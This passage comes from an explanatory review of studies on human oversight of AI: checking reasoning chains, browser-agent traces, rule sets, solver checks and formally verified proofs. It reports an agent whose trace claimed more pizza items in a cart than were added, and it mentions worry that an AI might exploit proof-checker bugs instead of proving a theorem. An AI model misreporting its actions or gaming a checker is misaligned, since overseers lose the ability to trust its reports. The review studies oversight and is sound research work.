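Disagreeing with a verdict seems to have made people more willing to report an error without making them any better at telling flawed chains from sound ones. Hits rose by 17 percentage points for omissions and 27 for the other errors, but false alarms also rose, by 23 points. This looks like belief bias, although someone who thinks a moral verdict is wrong has some reason to suspect the argument for it.

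The tone of the reasoning also affected how often people reported an error. When the researchers added words such as "definitely" and "obvious", 41% of people reported one, compared with 47% for neutral wording and 50% for hedged wording such as "perhaps". Tone had no significant effect on agreement or trust.

### Checking an agent's work

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as searching websites and filling in forms. The record of what it did, called a trace, can be far longer than a chain of reasoning. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how people check Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its trace contains screenshots, summaries and written explanations of its actions. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

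In the first study, people ran several tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. Among the attempts that finished, the result was wrong for 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 lists of tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 calculations of what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of those calculations, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three people noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer. In the incorrect pizza order, the trace listed three items as added to the cart when only two had been, and the participant believed it.

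Participants found the traces long and repetitive, so the second study tested three kinds of summary. People judged whether the agent, now running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, had answered a question correctly. They caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different questions, so this ranking is tentative. When people accepted wrong answers, they often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable or logical. A sensible plan can still fail, for example if the agent opens the right page but misses a line on it.

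The third study used GPT-5 and compared the original display with a new one. The new display marked each requirement with a tick, question mark or cross, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the relevant parts of the trace. Each person judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
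| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The paper doesn't report how many wrong answers people caught or how many right answers they accepted, but both counts can be worked out from its averages. By those counts, people caught no more wrong answers with the new interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from people accepting two more right answers, and it could easily be due to chance.

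The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, people were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so a manager could have taken low confidence as a reason to check again. With the new interface, they were about equally sure of both. But these averages rest on only 11 wrong acceptances per display. The increase in confidence is barely distinguishable from chance, and the time saved in catching wrong answers is not distinguishable from chance.

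Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. They had prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's own trace, so a requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. Participants also tended to check whatever was easy, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. They could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life, so 13 out of 24 may overstate how well people would do outside the study.

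Newer models have replaced GPT-4o and GPT-5, so the agent's failure rates are out of date. The way people checked its work is less likely to have changed. If newer agents make fewer and subtler mistakes, those mistakes may be even harder to catch.

### Which steps made a difference?

An overseer who finds a mistake in a chain will want to know whether it affected the answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested a related skill, which is telling which earlier step a given step depended on. They counted each sentence as a step and measured dependence by experiment. They deleted one earlier step, kept all the others, and had the model write the later step again. Step t depends on step c if

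M(q, all steps before t) ≉ M(q, all steps before t except c)

Here M gives the next step the model writes after question q and the steps shown, and ≉ means that the two versions differ in meaning. The researchers turned off randomness in the model's output, so only the deletion could cause a difference between the two versions.

The text came from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B, which had correctly solved 15 school mathematics problems. Eighty people with university degrees answered the same 50 questions. Each question marked four steps, and participants had to choose the only one whose removal would change a later step. As a hint, they saw how the changed step would begin.

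On average, people got 29% of the questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody scored above 48%. Spending longer on a question did not help, and neither did a scientific background or experience with AI. The most popular answer was right for only 40% of questions, and it was no more reliable on the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed. Taking the majority view of several overseers would therefore be only a partial remedy.

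One of the questions shows what went wrong. In the problem, Seattle has 20 sheep and Charleston has four times as many, and the later step multiplies 4 by 20. The right answer was "Seattle has 20 sheep," but people most often chose the step stating that Charleston has four times as many. Deleting that step made no difference, probably because another step repeated the same fact.

In the other example, the model made a long calculation of the price of some glasses and then wrote, "Wait, is that right?" That step depended on the opening words, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model went straight on to the total. Hardly anyone could have guessed this from the text.

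The test is harsh because it measures what the model writes next, not what answer it reaches. Deleting "Okay, let's see" may have removed a pause for checking without affecting the final price. The low scores show that a step's apparent role in an argument is a poor guide to its effect on the text that follows, but not that people misjudge which steps matter to the answer. They also don't show whether people can find errors, because the solutions were all correct.

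People did better on DeepSeek-R1's text (38%) than on Qwen-3's (21%). The Qwen-3 score is below chance, which suggests that people were following a consistent but mistaken idea of how the text worked. There were only about 25 questions per model, so the difference may come from the questions rather than the models. Levy and colleagues conclude that researchers should investigate reasoning text as an artefact rather than take it at face value.

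### Predicting the answer to a different question

An explanation that gives a false account of how the model reached its answer could still be useful if it helped people predict what the model would do next. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with 28 student volunteers and explanations written by GPT-4. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to an altered version of the question. They did this first without explanations and then with them.

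Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, where guessing would score 50%. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Accuracy depended mainly on how the question changed.

| Altered question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
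| Reverses an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| New question written by a language model | 46% to 58% | 47% to 58% |

Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations help people, but the evidence is weak. Chance could easily produce a rise of two percentage points with this many answers. Participants also always saw the explanations second, so practice may account for some of the increase in accuracy and confidence.

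One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 answered no and explained that Oscars have the wrong shape and weight and that the game would damage them. In the altered question, the Oscars had the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. This removes the objection about shape and weight but not the one about damage, so even a careful reader can't tell from the explanation what GPT-4 would answer.

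Explanations helped most when they stated a general criterion that also applied to the new question. Sometimes they misled people with a persuasive but irrelevant detail, and people abandoned a correct prediction for a wrong one. For example, one participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs and took it to mean that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous.

The researchers also had two AI judges, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.1, make predictions about three models. Explanations raised the judges' accuracy by about 31 and 15 percentage points on average, far more than people's. But the judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people had to choose. Much of the judges' improvement came from guessing more often. When GPT-4.1 made a prediction about GPT-4, explanations raised its accuracy by about five points at most. A follow-up by Hong and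 Roth (2026), *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used only AI judges and leaves open how closely the judges' results match people's.

### What is different about formal rules?

Several of these findings match those on formal rules. People overlooked omitted steps much as they approved capture-the-flag specifications that lacked a necessary condition. Participants in the third agent study accepted nearly all the right answers and almost half of the wrong ones, which resembles affirmation bias. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in capture the flag too, and rules about insulin doses made people feel that they understood a system without helping them predict its advice. People also had trouble with changed inputs when they used rules, since those answering questions about aliens did worst on counterfactual questions.

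The experiments on rules have no equivalent to the effect of tone, because a formula has no symbol for "definitely". Nobody can make the bank's income rule sound more certain without changing what it means.

The experiments on rules also had a fixed right answer, whereas people using the agent sometimes changed their minds about what they wanted. An overseer can't reliably check a result against a standard that is still changing. For example, the aquarium charged different prices on different days, and of the three people who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, another the highest and another the weekend price.

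The results on step dependence have no counterpart for the bank's rules either, because the rules show what each decision depends on. An overseer can delete the guarantor rule, apply the remaining rules to the same applicant and see whether the decision changes. People make mistakes when they do this, but the rules determine the answer, and more time or better training could help people find it. A language model's explanation of one answer often doesn't contain enough information to determine what the model would do in another case. The same is true of rules that only approximate a neural network, such as those that hid a model's use of race and gender from the law students. With either kind of explanation, the overseer has to test the model itself to find out.

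## Which formats and training improve checking?

A bank that cannot shorten its rules can still change their layout and how it trains the people who read them. A good layout can save a lot of time. Gains in accuracy are smaller and less certain, and people don't always prefer the format they perform best with.

### Tables and columns

A decision table sets out rules in a grid, with a fixed place for each condition. The bank's original rules would look like this:

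| High income | Recent default | Guarantor | Long employment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | | | Approve |
| | | Yes | Yes | Approve |
| Any other case | | | | Refuse |

An empty cell means the condition doesn't matter for that rule. Someone checking the policy on defaults can look down the "Recent default" column and see that the second approval rule's cell is empty.

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared tables with trees and written rules, using inexperienced participants. People answered faster, more accurately and more confidently with tables. They were slower, less accurate and less confident with larger models. The accuracy result agrees with that of Slack and colleagues but not with the alien experiments. Participants could also tell which questions were hard, unlike the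 people who judged specifications in capture the flag.

In *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) changed only the layout of the rules, because a table differs from a list in more than one way. Their 338 participants read 18 rules about eight facts, with at most three conditions per rule. The rules came from real diabetes data, but the researchers renamed the facts after minerals because people in a pilot study had guessed the answers from prior knowledge.

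One group saw the rules as an ordinary text list. The other three saw each fact in its own column, with its value shown in words and symbols, as a coloured graphic, or as both. In the first task, people were asked to find the most common prediction among the rules that applied to someone with, for example, high calcium. In the second, they were asked to find the most common value of one mineral among the rules that predicted high risk. Both tasks took about 40 seconds with the ordinary list.

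| Columns showing | Time saved, first task | Time saved, second task | Change in accuracy, first and second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and symbols | 18.4 s | 7.4 s | +3 and 0 points |
| Graphics | 19.4 s | 11.5 s | +2 and −2 points |
| Both | 18.6 s | 9.9 s | +2 and +1 points |

In the first task, columns saved about twice as much time as cutting ten lines to two did in the alien experiments. This suggests that a designer might gain more from rearranging rules than from cutting a few, though the comparison is loose because the tasks were different. Columns also take up more room than a list.

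The accuracy result is less informative because Yuan and colleagues designed the tasks to measure speed, and nearly everyone got the first one right whatever the layout. The tasks also didn't require anyone to notice a missing condition, so the loan table's apparent advantage for validation is still untested.

### Rules or weights?

Many explanations, like the one for apartment prices, use weights instead of rules. *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared the two in a study of 340 people recruited online. Participants saw six facts about a wine or a mushroom and predicted how a small neural network would classify it. They then had to change one fact to flip the network's answer.

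Some people were shown decision trees, some were shown weights, and some were shown one or the other at random on each trial. The trees had a depth of 2 or 3, and the other explanations had three or six weights. This difference in complexity had no significant effect, though the range was narrow. On some trials the researchers hid the explanation, so people had to remember it.

The explanations agreed with the network on 90% of the cases, so following them perfectly would have scored 90% on the prediction task, while guessing would have scored 50%. People scored 79% on mushrooms and 75% on wine when they could see the tree, and 64% on both when it was hidden. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. Overseers who work with rules should therefore keep them on the screen, even after using them for weeks.

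Neither format was better overall. People did better with rules than with weights on mushrooms when they could see the explanation (79% against 66%), but better with weights on wine when they worked from memory (72% against 64%). Rawshan and colleagues note that the mushroom tree was slightly smaller. The effect of one fact about a mushroom also depended more on the others, which a tree can express but a simple sum can't.

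Changing the network's answer was much harder. On wine, people managed it 44% of the time with weights and 27% with rules, and on mushrooms the formats did not differ significantly. The low score for rules is probably due partly to errors in the tree rather than bad reasoning. A tree can match a network on 90% of ordinary cases and still have its thresholds in the wrong places. People with rules tended to make small, cautious changes, which may have crossed the tree's threshold without reaching the network's.

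### A simulated reader

Rawshan and colleagues also built a computer model of how people use these explanations. They first asked 24 students to think aloud, and identified seven strategies, three for predicting an answer and four for changing it. The simulated reader makes a prediction in four steps.

1. Choose a strategy. The reader can follow the tree, work out the weighted sum roughly, or go by an impression of which facts matter.
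2. Read the explanation, or try to recall it if it is hidden.
3. Judge how strongly the evidence favours one answer.
4. Decide. Strong evidence makes the favoured answer more likely and the decision quicker. The model also assumes that people answer at random 5% of the time.

In the first step, the value of a strategy is

V = U − γT

where U is the probability of matching the network, T is the expected time in seconds, and γ is the cost of a second to that person. On wine, the model puts the time at 9.1 seconds for following the tree and 11.1 for going by impression. Suppose the tree gives the right answer 72% of the time and impressions 74%. If each second costs 0.02, the tree is worth 0.72 − 0.182 = 0.538 and impressions are worth 0.74 − 0.222 = 0.518. The simulated reader will usually follow the tree, accepting slightly lower accuracy to save two seconds. A neural network learns these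 choices by trial and error, starting with practice on other data.

Recall depends on how recently and how often the reader has used each piece of the explanation:

activation = ln(1/√t₁ + 1/√t₂ + …) − mismatches + random noise

Each t is the time since an earlier use, and a mismatch is any difference between the memory and what the reader is looking for. Ignoring noise, a threshold someone read 4 and 16 seconds ago has an activation of ln(0.5 + 0.25) = −0.29. One they read once, 100 seconds ago, has an activation of −2.30. A person whose cutoff is −1 will remember the first and forget the second.

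Trees are harder to remember than weights because each point in a tree has several parts. The simulated reader stores each weight as one memory, but it needs separate memories for the fact tested at each point, the threshold and the branches. Forgetting any of these can stop the reader from following the path. People can also mix them up. For example, one student compared a value with 0.56 when the threshold was 0.72.

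For weights, the strength of the evidence in the third step is

|sum of the contributions| / sum of their sizes

If three facts contribute +6, −2 and +1, the strength is 5/9, or 0.56. If they contribute +6, −5 and 0, the strength is 1/11, or 0.09, and the decision will be slow and close to a guess. For a tree, the strength is the total distance between the facts and the thresholds along the path.

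When the task is to flip the answer, the simulated reader with a tree can either pick a threshold on the path and move the fact across it, or repeat a change from an earlier trial. Repeating a change is quick but was the least accurate strategy. In the model, this kind of repetition accounts for about 43% of the trials with rules. Nobody observed people doing it that often, so the figure's accuracy depends on the model's.

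The researchers fitted the model to each participant separately, then compared simulated and real average accuracy across 12 conditions. The correlation was 0.91 for predictions, with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points, and 0.72 for flipping the answer, with a typical error of 5.5 points. These fits are good, but they don't show how well the model would predict a new group, because the same participants' answers were used to set its parameters. For people using rules on mushrooms, a much simpler model, which assumed that they followed the tree and occasionally made mistakes, did about as well.

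### Grouping details or leaving them out

A designer can also simplify the content of an explanation. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, tested two ways to do this. Removal deletes a condition that makes no difference to any of the cases being considered. If all the flowers have spiky leaves, the explanation does not need to mention them. Clustering merges details that lead to the same result, so "lives in water" and "lives in mud" both become "lives in water or mud".

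Participants saw two plants with explanations of why each belonged to a category, such as slow-growing cacti. They then classified six new plants without an explanation in front of them, and repeated the exercise for two other kinds of plant. There were four groups:

| Group | People | Accuracy compared with full explanation | Answer time compared with full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | 19 | – | – |
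| Clustering | 19 | Higher | No significant difference |
| Removal | 15 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Clustering and removal | 44 | Higher | Shorter |

Clustering improved understanding, although the overall effect on accuracy was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Saribatur and colleagues credit removal with reducing effort, which they measured by answer time. Removal alone did not significantly reduce answer time, but people given both clustering and removal answered faster than people given clustering alone, which suggests that removal helped. With only 15 people in the removal group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect there.

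The clusters had no names. The alien experiments also showed that people read combinations faster when they were spelled out, so a bank might do better to write "guarantor and long employment" than to invent a word for that combination.

Removing conditions is risky for validation because the result depends on which cases the designer considers. If nobody in the bank's sample had a recent default, the condition "no recent default" would make no difference to any case, and removal would delete it from the income rule. The overseer would then read an explanation that lacks the one condition the policy is about.

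### Showing reasoning one step at a time

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared plain text with three interactive displays for presenting the written reasoning of language models. One showed the reasoning a step at a time, another turned it into lines of simple code, and the third drew it as a graph with arrows between the quantities. All three put a summary of the problem beside the reasoning and gave each quantity its own colour.

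The 125 participants, mostly undergraduates, each checked ten solutions to school mathematics problems. Nine solutions contained a planted error and one was correct. They said whether each solution was right and, if not, which step was wrong.

| Display | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
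| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

Someone who answered "wrong" every time would have given the correct verdict 90% of the time, so the first column is hard to interpret. A display could raise that score just by making people more suspicious. The second column is much better evidence because the solutions had four to seven steps, so a suspicious person who picked a step at random would usually pick the wrong one. All three interactive displays significantly improved this score. No other display took significantly more or less time than plain text.

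Each person saw one example of each of nine types of error, including miscalculations, missing steps, invented facts and wrong units. People tended to do better with the interactive displays on most types, but the difference was not significant for any single type. With about 31 people per display, only a very large difference would have been significant. It therefore remains unclear whether a graph helps people notice a missing step, the hardest kind of error in the study of moral reasoning.

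These results are more encouraging than those for the new display of an agent's work, which did not help people catch more wrong answers. One possible reason is that Zhou and colleagues' displays only rearranged the steps, while the agent's display also added green ticks that could be wrong. The mathematics problems were also self-contained, so people could find every error without leaving the page. The displays changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show whether the colours, the summary or the step-by-step layout helped most.

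### Do people like what works?

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, preference and performance mostly agreed. People were most satisfied with the graph and least with plain text. But they found the code most engaging and said they would most like to study mathematics with the step-by-step text.

In other studies, people's opinions of a format did not match how well they did with it. Halverson (1993), in *An empirical investigation comparing IF-THEN rules and decision tables*, followed 30 students for eight weeks as they learned to write rules for expert systems. By the end they preferred tables, but their if-then rules were more complete and more correct. In the plant experiment, people given clustered explanations did better but did not find them more useful or feel significantly more confident. Yuan and colleagues expected people to be more confident with the familiar text list, but those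 given columns were about as confident or slightly more so. A bank that chose a format by asking staff which they liked could easily choose the wrong one.

### Loan officers who enjoy thinking

Some people may be better suited to checking than others. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, looked for such a difference among 288 people who decided whether to approve loans. They split the participants into a high and a low group by need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. They measured this with a six-question survey and did not measure ability, despite the paper's title.

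Participants practised on eight applications with feedback and then judged eight more without it. They had one of six kinds of help:

- no AI
- an AI's prediction, with its confidence and overall accuracy
- the prediction and three similar applicants
- the prediction and the contribution of each fact
- the prediction and a rule
- the prediction and three altered applications that would have led to the opposite decision

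The rule listed conditions under which the AI nearly always gave the same answer, along with how reliable the rule was and how many cases it covered. The AI was wrong about three of the eight applications.

People who said in a survey that they enjoyed thinking were no more accurate with explanations than people who didn't, and they didn't find the decisions any easier. Both groups said they relied most on the applicant's details, then on the explanation, and least on the AI's prediction and confidence. A bank would gain little by using this survey to select overseers. Intelligence might matter more, but in the data that Attridge and Inglis combined, more intelligent people did better on only some of the inferences a rule requires.

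The kind of help also made little difference. None of the formats, including rules, improved accuracy by the strict standard Cau and Spano set. The altered applications came closest, but people found them harder to understand than the contributions of each fact. A follow-up analysis suggests that the altered applications helped mainly when the AI was wrong, which is when an overseer most needs help, but Cau and Spano had not planned that analysis in advance.

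The AI's confidence had a much clearer effect. When it was high, people followed the prediction more often and found the decision easier. This is useful if the confidence is well founded, but the AI was highly confident in two of its three mistakes.

### What can training do?

Training probably helps most with the notation. Experts in Z made far fewer mistakes than novices, although people who stick with a formal language for years may have been good at logic to begin with. Training could also target many specific misreadings, such as ignoring brackets or thinking that "until" allows the awaited event never to happen. An hour on the five or six most common misreadings might improve checking more than a general course in logic.

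Reviewers need some practice before a bank can compare formats. In Halverson's study, students were more consistent with tables after four weeks, and if-then rules showed an advantage only after eight. Most of the other experiments lasted less than an hour, and a trial that short may favour whichever format is easiest to learn.

Basic instruction doesn't work for everyone. Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people, nearly half of those who took a short test on the explanations after a tutorial, because they failed it. As in the alien experiments, many of them may have been careless rather than confused, but a bank should still test its overseers after training instead of assuming the training worked.

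It is less clear that training improves validation. Practice questions with feedback did not prevent the low scores in capture the flag, and making people construct examples took twice as long for no clear gain. But those exercises left people to find their own way of searching. Rawshan and colleagues suggest a tutorial that teaches people the strategy that works best for the explanation they are given. In their simulations of people using weights on the wine task, going by impression was right 73% of the time and rough arithmetic only 48%, so the choice of strategy could matter a lot. They have not yet tested the tutorial on people.

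Training for validation would teach overseers to start from the forbidden outcome. A bank could test this strategy by teaching it to half of its overseers and giving everyone the same mix of sound and faulty rule sets. By a rough calculation, detecting an increase in hits from 50% to 65% would take about 170 judgments of faulty rule sets in each half, or 17 overseers judging ten each. They would need to judge as many sound rule sets, because the training could also lead them to see faults that aren't there.

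## Which parts of the check can a machine take over?

A computer can check every case for a forbidden outcome, while even a well-trained overseer may miss one. But this search answers only one of the four questions involved in checking an explanation, and computers help less with the other three.

| Question | At the bank | What a computer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the conclusion follow from the rules? | Do the rules ever approve someone with a recent default? | Settle it, given enough time |
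| Do the rules match the model? | Does the neural network decide as the rules say? | Settle it for small models or short lists of possible inputs, otherwise estimate |
| Do the named conditions mean what they say? | Has someone recorded as having "long employment" really had a steady job? | Compare records, once people have decided what the words mean |
| Is the rule what people want? | Should a recent default rule out a loan? | Show people what the rule leads to |

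### Asking for a counterexample

A solver looks for values that make a formula true. To check the policy on defaults, the bank gives it the outcome that should never happen:

recent default ∧ ((high income ∧ ¬recent default) ∨ (guarantor ∧ long employment))

The applicant must have a recent default, so the income rule fails and the guarantor rule has to succeed. The solver returns an applicant with a recent default, a guarantor and long employment, and can set the income to either value.

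An overseer can confirm this counterexample by applying the rules to that one applicant. The solver lets the overseer do simulation, which people do well, instead of validation, which they do badly.

With the repaired rules, the formula becomes

recent default ∧ ¬recent default ∧ (high income ∨ (guarantor ∧ long employment))

which contradicts itself, so the solver reports that no such applicant exists. This leaves the overseer with no example to look at, but many solvers can write out a proof for a separate, simpler program to check.

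The bank can also find out what else the repair changed by asking for applicants whom the old and new rules treat differently. There are two kinds, which differ only in income, and both have a default, a guarantor and long employment. The repair changes their decisions from approval to refusal and affects no other applicants.

### Comparing the rules with the model

If the bank's computer decides by following the rules, the rules match the model unless the program has a bug. If a neural network decides, the bank can run it on all 16 kinds of applicant and list every case where its decision differs from the rules. Even with 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, a computer could test every kind. The list should include kinds of applicant who don't appear in the bank's records, since they may reveal something the rules leave out.

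Nobody can try every input when the inputs include exact sums of money or free text. Engineers can translate a small network's arithmetic into a formula and use a solver to search for an input where the network's decision differs from the one the rules give. This becomes much harder as networks grow, and a language model that reads whole files is far too large for this method.

A machine can still compare the rules with the network on a random sample of applicants. If they agree on all 3,000 applicants in the sample, the bank can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about one in 1,000, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. This holds only for applicants like those in the sample, and a small group of people could still get decisions that the rules don't describe.

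### A proof that nobody has to read

The most extreme example of leaving a check to machines comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The proof, made with Anthropic's model Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Someone reading ten lines a minute would need about 14 working years to read it.

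The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

- Experts had carefully vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers had accepted the proof.

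Only the first of these required anyone to understand the mathematics. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one checker took 3 minutes and 15 seconds to process the whole proof on a powerful computer.

The checkers can have bugs. Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding these bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an AI do this unless someone asked it to. The Lean community protects against this by using several independent checkers, including two that are mathematically proven to be unable to accept a false proof.

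The statement people had to vet is only two lines of code. In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is ½.

Even this short statement caused trouble at first. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how David Loeffler and Michael Stoll defined zeta for Mathlib. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, the version of the statement that Loeffler first announced did not exclude s = 1. Zeta has no mathematical value there, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. If that arbitrary value had been zero, the "Riemann hypothesis" in Lean would have been trivially false. Two other mathematicians pointed out the problem. The value turned out to be about −0.977, so the omission did no harm, but nobody could have known this from the statement alone.

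According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives several examples. One is a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The faulty version covers all of Lean's natural numbers, including zero, and is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as well formed, although nobody could prove it.

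A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

Some statements are also long. One recent machine-checked theorem classifies the finite simple groups (the building blocks of symmetry), and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions.

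The bank could divide the work in the same way, with an overseer reading the one-line policy and a solver checking the rules against it, however many there are. The policy could again be too weak. A rule set that refused everyone would comply with the policy on defaults, so the bank also needs to state whom it must approve.

Mathlib's definitions are all written down, but some of the bank's conditions refer to things in the world. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose instructions mention "a blue ball". Before a computer can apply them, someone has to choose the sensors, decide which shades count as blue, and say what makes it the same ball a minute later. Similarly, someone has to decide how career breaks and zero-hours contracts affect "long employment". A solver treats the phrase as a label, so its answer doesn't depend on what the phrase means.

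### Can a computer check a specification that another one wrote?

Somebody has to write the policy as a formula, and language models can now draft it. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a solver can compare two formulas, but not a formula with what the user had in mind.

One method tries to check specifications without the user. A language model writes the specification for a small program in two invented notations, which give the same formula different structures. The method accepts the specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. Having to express the idea differently is meant to make the model less likely to repeat a mistake.

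A simple vote among formulas can choose a wrong one. One task was to find the last place in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or to answer −1 if there is no such place. Of 30 formulas from one model, only five were right. Eight made the same mistake of allowing −1 even when such a place existed, so a vote would have chosen them. Like the bank's guarantor rule, they allowed all the right cases but also a wrong one.

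Dai and colleagues scored the accepted specifications on correct outputs from a reference program and wrong outputs from mutants, which are buggy versions of a program. Specifications that allowed the correct outputs caught 98.6% of mutants on one set of tasks and 96.2% on a harder set. The best alternative method caught 92.8% and 78.3%, respectively.

But many accepted specifications were still faulty. Depending on the model and the tasks, only 44% to 69% allowed every correct output and caught every mutant. The method accepted at least one specification for 30% of the easier tasks and 9% of the harder ones. In 38 of the method's 216 failures, the solver left some comparison unresolved, usually because it ran out of time. The researchers used small models, so the strongest current ones would probably do better.

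Passing these tests shows only that a specification handles the tested outputs correctly. The tests also require a program known to be correct, which a bank with a new policy does not have.

Sometimes the right answer depends on a choice that nobody has made. One task was to check whether any rotation of one word appears inside another, but the instructions didn't specify what to do if the word to be rotated is empty. In that case, the answer was no for eight of ten formulas in one notation and yes for all ten in the other. The disagreement revealed the omission, but only the user could decide what the answer should be.

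### What did the experts see?

In Ye and Yin's method, a language model translates an English requirement into signal temporal logic, and the system then turns the formula back into English. The user reads this version and either accepts it or explains what is wrong, for up to ten rounds. In most of the experiments, language models stood in for the user.

Experts audited 634 formulas that this automated version had accepted, and rejected five of them (0.8%). Ye and Yin say that a formula had to match the whole intended requirement to pass, but they don't say whether the experts read the formulas, the English restatements, or both.

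Either the formula or its restatement could have hidden errors. In surveys by Greenman and colleagues, even researchers sometimes misread short formulas. Restatements are easier to read but can be wrong. In one case, the system restated "greater than" as "not equal to" in all ten rounds, so the simulated user kept rejecting a correct formula. In another, the automated judge accepted a wrong formula because the grouping of "and" and "or" was unclear.

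The audit could therefore have missed errors, and it provides no way to estimate how many. Ye and Yin don't report planting errors to measure what share the experts caught, or how often the experts agreed with each other. If the experts caught 40% of the wrong formulas, their five rejections would mean that 12 or 13 were wrong, or 2% of the total. If they caught 10%, about 50 were wrong, or 8%.

Two of the paper's own examples of accepted formulas look wrong as printed:

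- Hazard lights must start flashing within half a second whenever the driver presses a switch or the car places an emergency call. The accepted formula has no "always", so it covers only the starting moment.
- A drone must reach a band of altitudes within 40 seconds and then stay there for five minutes. The accepted formula requires it to be outside the band until it is inside. The paper defines "until" to include the moment of arrival, when the drone would have to be both inside and outside, so no flight can satisfy the formula.

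These may be slips in writing up the examples. A solver could catch the drone problem by searching for a flight that satisfies the formula and finding none. It would miss the hazard light problem, because that formula can be satisfied but expresses a rule nobody wanted.

Ye and Yin also simulated a careless judge who accepted wrong formulas 10% of the time. With one of the weaker models, this judge accepted a formula for 92% of requirements, but only 62.5% of requirements ended with a correct formula, down from 76% with a careful judge. Extra rounds make this worse, because each gives the judge another chance to accept a wrong formula. If all ten versions were wrong, the probability of accepting one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With the strongest model, which rarely needed a second round, accuracy fell only from 99.5% to 97.4%.

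The researchers replaced the simulated user with real people in 280 sessions. People accepted a formula in 154 of the 160 sessions with the four strongest models, but the paper doesn't report how many of those formulas were right.

### Can an AI stand in for the human reader?

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so some researchers test explanations on language models instead. A model reads an explanation of another AI system and predicts that system's answers. The accuracy of its predictions is the explanation's score.

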